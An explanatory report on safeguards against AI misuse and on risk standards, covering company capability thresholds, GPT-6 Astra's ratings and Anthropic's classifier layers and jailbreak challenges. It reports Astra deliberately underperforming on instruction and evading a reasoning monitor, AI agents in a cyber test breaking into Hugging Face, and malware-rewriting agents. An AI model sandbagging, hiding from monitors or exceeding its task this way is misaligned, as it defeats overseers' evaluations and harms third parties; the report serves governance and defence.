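# Safeguards against the misuse of AI and the risk standards they are meant to meet

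## What counts as misuse of AI, and what is a risk standard?

Misuse of AI means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Someone who has a chatbot write messages for a romance scam misuses it, and so does someone who asks it how to make a nerve agent. Companies, governments and others try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures that make misuse harder, detect it or limit its damage. Some also write risk standards. A risk standard is a written rule that defines a level of danger and states what a developer must do once a model reaches it.

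Misuse differs from other harms caused by AI because it is intentional. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), written by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review initiated by governments and guided by more than 100 experts, similarly distinguishes malicious use, its term for misuse, from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as job losses.

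If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient dies, the chatbot has malfunctioned. If a poisoner asks the same chatbot for a lethal dose and gets a correct answer, that is misuse, even though the model worked perfectly. An AI agent that deletes files after its user told it to leave them alone has also malfunctioned, since nobody wanted the result. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. A more accurate model causes fewer accidents but is also more useful to criminals. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI post about an earlier generation of models, noted that GPT-4's factual mistakes limited what it could do in a cyberattack.

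People disagree about what is harmful, and Anderljung and Hazell concede that this makes misuse a political concept. For example, the United States government treats China's use of AI for domestic surveillance as misuse, but the Chinese government presumably does not. Anderljung and Hazell limit their discussion to cases that large parts of society would call harmful. In practice, a company's usage policy determines what counts as misuse on its own service.

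### Common misuse and severe misuse

Fraud, sexual images of real people and influence campaigns make up much of the everyday misuse of AI. The FBI's report for 2025, the first to count AI-related scams, listed 22,364 complaints about them and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to cyber-enabled crime. The figures for AI-related scams are probably too low, because embarrassed victims often don't report the crime.

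Much of the recent detail on individual cases comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company found on its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company picked its most notable cases, so they show what people attempt but are a poor guide to how often they attempt it. In the fraud case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as most of the people, and the studio hired real people for the video calls. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting.

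The influence case involved a platform that an Istanbul technology company sold as a service. The platform's operators used Claude to target voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, run about a thousand fake social media accounts and fabricate dossiers against an opposition politician. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread into real communities.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating the undressing of women. The finding describes the apps on sale, and there are no good figures on the number of victims. Several jurisdictions have passed laws against such sexual images.

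Severe misuse means using AI for biological or chemical weapons or major cyberattacks. A single success can do enormous damage, so stopping nine in ten attempts may be far from enough, even though it would be a good result against spam.

The clearest recent cyber case is an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state. Its operators built AI agents that checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Attacks like this may soon no longer be rare. Anthropic also describes lone criminals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

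A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, hiding behind American servers and an anonymous email address. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so every exchange took place on its weakest ones. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical, so the uplift, meaning the added chance of success that a model gives someone over the tools they already have, was small.

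It is uncertain whether the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases were misusing AI at all. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and it reported that it could not determine whether their research was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* presents the whole set of cases as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That is right about the dating app and espionage cases, but the facts of the biology cases don't establish attempted misuse, at least if the definition of misuse depends on intent.

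### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, a person who intends harm acquires the capabilities to do it, from AI and from other sources. Next, the misuse reaches its victims. Finally, the perpetrator and the victims face the consequences. A safeguard can act at any of these stages. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they use sexual deepfakes as an example. A company can block its image generator from producing them, a social media platform can find them and stop people sharing them, and a court can punish whoever made them.

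The main types of safeguard fall on the chain as follows.

| Safeguard | Stage | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Capability | Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Request filters | Capability | A classifier, which is a separate program, judges each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones |
| Access checks | Capability | The company verifies who a customer is before it opens an account or unlocks a sensitive ability |
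| Account monitoring | Capability and response | The company looks for patterns across a user's requests, then warns, restricts or bans the user and may inform the police |
| Measures outside the company | All three | Chemical suppliers screen orders, platforms take down fakes, courts punish offenders |

Most of what an AI company can do falls within the first stage. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, sorts current practice differently, into data filtering and later training, monitoring and access control, and testing before release. That list is useful for comparing developers, but it leaves out measures in wider society, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats as a necessary complement to technical ones.

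Some first-stage safeguards help later ones work but do not directly prevent misuse. For example, a platform can use a hidden watermark to recognise a generated image as artificial, and investigators may be able to use a log of outputs to trace the image to an account.

Early safeguards tend to restrict legitimate users along with misusers. A developer deciding what a model may write about violence has to set the same rule for novelists and stalkers, whereas a platform moderator or a judge can see what a person did with the text. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to intervene at later stages when that is enough. They would restrict capabilities when the possible harm is very large, when later measures work badly, or when a restriction can single out misusers fairly precisely. Nerve agents meet the first two conditions, since a victim has little defence and punishment comes too late.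 Phishing emails meet neither very well, and they also look much like marketing emails, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse many honest users.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much of the chain a developer controls depends on where the model runs. When a developer hosts the model on servers it controls, users send requests through a website or programming interface and receive answers, but never the model itself. The developer can filter requests and answers, keep records, close accounts and change any of these measures quickly.

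An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever downloads it controls how it runs, including any filters around it. Clifford points out that a user can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from several of Meta's downloadable Llama models for under $200. The developer has no account to suspend and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, no way to recall the model. Filtering the training data holds up better, because a user cannot simply re-enable knowledge the model never acquired. Measures outside the company also still work. A chemical supplier, for example, can screen an order whichever model the customer consulted.

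Open release has large benefits for research and business, particularly for people with few resources, and closing every model would give up those benefits.

A company that hosts its model can ban a user, but the ban may not stop what the user has already built. In a case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which cut off the design work, but the finished platform ran on local machines with a local model, so the ban did not affect it. Hosting also gives a company control over only its own model. In another Anthropic case, a reseller serving virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

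### Dual use and the price of a safeguard

Knowledge is dual-use when the same answer can help a defender and an attacker. For example, an attacker and a security team hired by a network's owner could both ask how best to break into that network, and the correct answer would be the same. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and penalizes toxicity, and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, an ordinary 2015 laptop had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

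Asking users about their purpose does not solve the problem, because attackers lie and some people may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In one of the company's recent cases, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules. The stated goal was painkillers, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. The company's classifier let most of this work through by design, because its purpose was to keep known mass-casualty weapons from novices. A stricter classifier would have blocked the atlas, but also a lot of pain research.

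Any safeguard that acts on dual-use requests therefore gives up some good uses to prevent some bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of ratios. In simplified form, for a filter that blocks whatever it flags:

harm prevented ÷ value lost = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per legitimate use) × (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of legitimate uses flagged)

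A result above 1 favours the filter. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of a million requests on some topic come from people planning harm, and that the filter flags 95% of these misuses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for every misuse it stops. The filter is worth having only if the average misuse does more than about 105 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. This is clearly true for help with a pandemic virus but not for a rude limerick about a politician, where a filter with the same error rates would be a mistake. Nobody knows these numbers precisely for real requests, especially the harm from an attack that has not happened, so people who estimate the danger differently will disagree about the same filter.

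### The parts of a risk standard

A risk standard settles such arguments in advance, by tying a stated level of danger to a stated response. To be usable it needs five things: a harm, a level, a way of measuring that level, a required safeguard, and someone who checks. An invented standard for companies that sell voice cloning could look like this:

1. The harm is telephone fraud in which a criminal imitates a member of the victim's family.
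2. The level is reached when listeners mistake the cloned voice of a relative for the real one more than half the time.
3. To measure it, 200 volunteers listen to short recordings, some real and some cloned, before each new version goes on sale.
4. Above that level, the company must make each speaker prove consent by reading out a sentence that the service has just made up. Hired testers who try to cheat this check may succeed in at most one attempt in 20.
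5. An outside laboratory that the company did not choose repeats both tests and reports to a regulator, who can halt sales.

Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, so a product of that quality would far exceed the threshold.

The rule works only if it has all five parts. Without the listening test, the company and its critics would have no agreed way to settle whether the clones are convincing. Without the fourth part, nobody would have to act on a warning, and without the laboratory, the company would evaluate its own work. Even with all five parts, there is a residual risk, because one attempt in 20 may still get past the consent check.

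The level in this example is a capability threshold because it concerns what the product can do. A risk threshold would instead limit the likelihood and size of the harm, for instance by capping yearly losses from cloned-voice fraud. Risk is closer to what the public cares about, but it is much harder to measure before release because losses also depend on how many criminals try, how wary their victims are and what the banks do.

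AI companies set out their own risk standards in safety frameworks, documents that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, most without a legal duty to do so. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define their thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. The science behind them is also young. Products in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability target, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

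## How are levels of dangerous capability defined and measured?

Legislators and companies have based the thresholds in their risk standards on four things: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the risk it creates, and the size of the harm it could contribute to. They often combine several of these in one document.

### Four ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a developer trains a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once that number passes 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates the number as six times the model's parameters times the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

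6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the line. Doubling the data would push the model over it.

A developer can calculate this number before training begins, when there is no model to test. But compute is a poor guide to danger. MegaSyn, the drug-design program that listed thousands of toxins on an old laptop, would fall far below the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also credits reasoning methods with unlocking new abilities with less training than before, so a fixed number of operations produces more ability over time. The count also doesn't reflect whether a model has safeguards. Compute is therefore most useful as an easy way to pick out models that should be properly tested. The EU law allows for errors by letting the European Commission add models below the threshold and letting developers argue that their models above it should be excluded.

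A capability threshold describes something a model can do or can help a person do. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, for example, covers a model that gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A developer can test for such a capability before release, and the threshold closely reflects how the harm would happen. However, it doesn't account for how many people would try to misuse the model or how well the safeguards would stop them.

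A risk threshold limits the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. In civil aviation, for example, the makers of an airliner must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Of the three AI companies discussed below, Google comes closest to setting such a threshold. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the sum, over all possible attacks, of each attack's damage multiplied by its probability. Google does not quantify this threshold, and in practice it tests what the model can do. Of the four measures, risk is the only one that falls when safeguards improve, though it is also the hardest to estimate.

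California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI also defines "severe harm" by its size, but sets the threshold much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore be catastrophic under California's law but too small for OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms.

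People can usually agree on the size of a harm after it has happened, but beforehand a harm threshold only helps a developer decide which disasters to look for. The words "single incident" in California's test also exclude damage that builds up slowly. For example, the AI-enabled scams that the FBI counted in 2025 would not meet the test even if their total cost had passed $1 billion. SB 53 also uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to select models, and leaves large developers to write their own capability thresholds.

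### The levels in three company frameworks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic base their frameworks mainly on capability. OpenAI's High level covers abilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, and its Critical level covers those that create a new kind of danger.

| Company and level | A model reaches it when it can | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic training meaningful help to make a known weapon | Strong security during development, and misuse safeguards before outside release |
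| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without a person | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
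| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same halt |
| Google, tracked level, weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Safeguards, and a review of the residual risk before outside release |
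| Google, critical levels, weapons, cyber and manipulation | Add expected harm at severe scale | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security for the model's weights |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic training make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Filters for weapons requests and stronger security for the weights |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Significantly help expert teams make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Stronger measures, many of them recommendations to the whole industry |

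The Anthropic rows describe the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to hold a model back until the matching safeguards were ready. The third version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do, and relies more on published reports about risk. It has no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

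OpenAI's rows come from the April 2025 version of its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for the Californian and European rules, but still described that framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced that it would revise the framework, but its September assessment of GPT-6 Astra used the same two conditions for Critical cyber ability.

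The frameworks differ most in how they treat models that stay inside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even if the company never plans to release it. Google requires its misuse safeguards only for outside release, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google has an exploratory level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework because the risk did not meet its criteria, and handles it through usage policies.

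OpenAI measures a model's uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. The choice of baseline matters because small increases in uplift can add up. If a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, it could release a series of models that never reached a capability threshold, even though the final model was far more dangerous than the first.

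### Placing a model on a level

At OpenAI, a model first goes through automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives", which include trials by experts and studies with volunteers. The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, with the scores informing the judgment but not determining it.

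Question sets are the cheapest tests. To see whether GPT-6 Astra could help a novice in the laboratory, OpenAI used four of them, mostly about finding out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, gives these results:

| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
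| Virology problems, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Most of these thresholds are roughly the score that the top fifth of human experts reached. For the hands-on questions, the threshold is the score of the experts' most common answers.

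The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal shows nothing about what the model knows. On the 60 hands-on questions, Astra's scores amount to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Its score is well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and well above it if they count as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of the score in its own tests. On OpenAI's hands-on questions, that method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

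OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four tests and treated it as High "precautionarily". That was the right call, but the evidence is weaker than three passes out of four suggest. OpenAI thinks two of the passed tests may be so easy that they don't distinguish strong models from one another, and it may retire them. Answering questions about a failed experiment is also much easier than running a successful one.

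An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers let some volunteers use the model while others use only the internet, then compare the two groups' results. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%.

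Someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out, so in mid-2025 the research group Active Site had 153 novices try harmless tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

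Both trials used models that were surpassed long ago, so they are better evidence about the method than about the present danger. Companies rely on question sets because such trials are slow. The laboratory trial took a whole summer, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does use laboratory uplift studies, though, and has not ruled out changing its biological rating of Astra after further ones.

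Any of these tests can miss an ability that attackers later draw out with better prompts, extra tools or more time. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google builds in a margin with "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. Suppose the critical level were 80 points on some test and models gained up to 10 points between full assessments. An alert at 70 would give Google time to act. If models start improving faster, Google can test more often or lower the alert threshold. It can also raise the threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company could also use that freedom to raise a threshold because it had become inconvenient.

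A margin of this kind assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the test. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that the company probably could not reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed in secret.

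### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI reached its cyber rating for Astra in two steps. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical ability in the model, then still in development. OpenAI tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra did meet the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so.

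Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were already public and some may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

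Trials on real software gave stronger evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. That took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in an operating system set up to resist attack, and to use one of them to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

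Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results come close to OpenAI's definition of Critical but don't clearly meet it. The closest condition requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert trials that OpenAI describes in detail covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests covered more kinds of system, but they give reason to doubt that those systems were hardened. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened", since OpenAI's browser was an official release with its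 normal protections.

OpenAI was still right to choose the higher rating. If that rating was too high, it caused some delay and some inconvenience for honest users, whereas rating a Critical model as High could have left a very dangerous tool with safeguards that were too weak.

OpenAI's framework called for a halt to development at this level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, instead describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, while smaller-scale training continued. The company said it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which AI agents running a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In 2025 OpenAI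 had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but the August post still described the update as future work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

Astra's biological rating stayed at High. OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction to check for the Critical level, and Astra passed none. It came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of predicting which animals' cells some bat coronaviruses could enter, a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set the thresholds for the coronavirus test and two of the others partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that choosing them was difficult.

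The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026 with the same split in its ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates it Critical for cyberattacks but only High for biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in a third category, AI self-improvement. Outside evidence broadly supports the biology rating. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports closely, doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident in that judgment.

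A model can be Critical in one field and High in another because the levels describe different abilities in each. In biology, a model could become much better at coaching novices without getting closer to Critical, which depends on helping experts create something new or on doing the whole job without people. The newer tests are aimed at those abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which the model had to predict the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it ran parts of a simulated laboratory on harmless organisms.

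### Are capability levels too vague?

One complaint critics make about capability levels is that the wording is too loose to bind anyone. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, called the standard for High safeguards very vague and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. The Astra case supports this complaint, because OpenAI does not define how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Two careful testers could look at the same results and disagree about the rating.

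Exact numbers would fix this only for a while. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score of 90% on ExploitBench, Astra could have reached that score partly because it had memorized old flaws. OpenAI has already retired its older cyber tests because its models had become too good at them. Some discretion is therefore unavoidable, and OpenAI used it cautiously in Astra's case. But a company under commercial pressure could use the same discretion to rate a model lower than it deserves.

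The other, more serious complaint is that a capability level determines when a developer should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google requires a residual risk at "an acceptable level". Neither gives a figure, and Google admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

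The level of risk a developer accepts can also depend on its competitors. When Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment if it says so publicly, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer follows it, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable.

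The usual reply is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to put a limit on it. An invented example shows how large the problem is. For attacks with biological weapons, a simple estimate would be:

extra deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose one expert expects 20 attempts a year, thinks a model adds half a percentage point to each attempt's chance of success, and expects 10,000 deaths from a success. That gives 20 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 1,000 extra deaths a year. Another expert agrees on the deaths per success but expects two attempts a year and an added chance of a hundredth of a percentage point, which gives 2 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 2. The estimates differ by a factor of 500, and current evidence can't show which expert is right. A regulator with a limit of 10 extra deaths a year would ban the model under the first estimate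 and approve it under the second. Uplift studies help estimate only the added chance of success, and the laboratory trial could not establish whether AI helped or hindered.

This is a good reason not to make a risk estimate the test for release, but it doesn't justify leaving the acceptable risk unstated. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a sensible compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies should first state how much risk they will accept, then use that limit to set the capability levels, and rely mainly on those levels for decisions about particular models. OpenAI, for example, could have stated what yearly chance of a severe cyberattack it would accept from Astra once the safeguards were in place. Outside experts would have disputed the figure, but they would have known what OpenAI meant by "sufficient".

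## How does an AI system block a dangerous request?

Once a model reaches a capability threshold such as OpenAI's High level, its developer must add safeguards. If someone asks a hosted chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical for a nerve agent, a well-defended service has up to four layers that can block the answer: the model's own training, a classifier that checks the request, a classifier that checks the answer as it is written, and a probe that monitors the model's internal activity. Each layer misses some attacks, so developers combine them in the hope that one will block what another misses.

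### The path of a request

Refusal training is the oldest layer. Developers collect dangerous requests, including ones that have gotten past the model before, and train the model to decline them. This is usually enough to stop a bluntly worded request for a nerve agent. But the model learns from examples, and an attacker can word a request so that it resembles none of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as code instead of ordinary text.

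The input classifier is separate from the main model. In Anthropic's system, it is a second language model that the company has retrained for this task. It reads the whole request before the main model answers and scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer, the service blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

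If the request gets past this check, the main model starts to answer. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate gets too high. Checking only the finished answer would be safer, but users would have to wait for it. When an answer is cut off midway, some harmful text may already be on the screen. When Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 attacks against one version of the system, this happened in 117 of them. The surrounding software can also fail. In an earlier trial, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

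The same team measured what each layer adds by replaying a sample of attacks that human testers had written. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training and 14% against the normal model. The 16% figure is low probably because the testers had often changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave little useful detail. Adding the input classifier cut the normal model's rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. These early classifiers also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version did even better on the same attacks while refusing about 1.74%, although the attacks weren't designed to beat it.

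Both classifiers are language models, so they have to process all the text a second time. A probe avoids most of that cost by reusing work that the main model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its internal layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

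Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The developer finds the weights by training the probe on many exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. A high score means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so Anthropic's probes average the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

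### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the filters should block and allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The published rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. A much longer list of permitted topics includes school chemistry, common medicines, cleaning products and fireworks. Without this second list, a classifier tends to flag harmless chemistry questions.

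Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. A version of its model without refusal training writes requests on every topic in the constitution and both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes examples in which the first refused by mistake. Programs then translate and rephrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and a third model generates new attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers train on plenty of ordinary material.

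Anthropic trains the input and output classifiers on this collection and sets their thresholds. Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals under fixed limits. One limit was that the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of real conversations.

The main advantage of this method is speed. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters without collecting examples by hand. But the filters can only be as good as the rules and the generated examples, and real users ask things that neither covers.

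### The first tests

In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of two versions of the system, and each version produced some of the best-known results. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Of those invited, 183 actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, but none found a universal jailbreak. They submitted 113 reports, and in nine of them the model gave reasonably detailed answers to more than six questions.

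This was the version that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that blocks so much will also stop many attacks, so the result was encouraging but gave little evidence of how well a usable filter would work.

The second version was much more practical, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tried 10,000 synthetic attack prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers needed 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the random sample of 5,000, which is few enough that chance could explain it. That increase applies only to the narrow chemical rules, while the figure of 1.74% comes from the same improved method with the prototype's broader rules.

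Programs had written those 10,000 prompts, and a fixed list can't adapt as people do. So in February 2025, Anthropic opened a version with chemical weapons rules to the public for a week. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. The system withstood the attacks for five days. In the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

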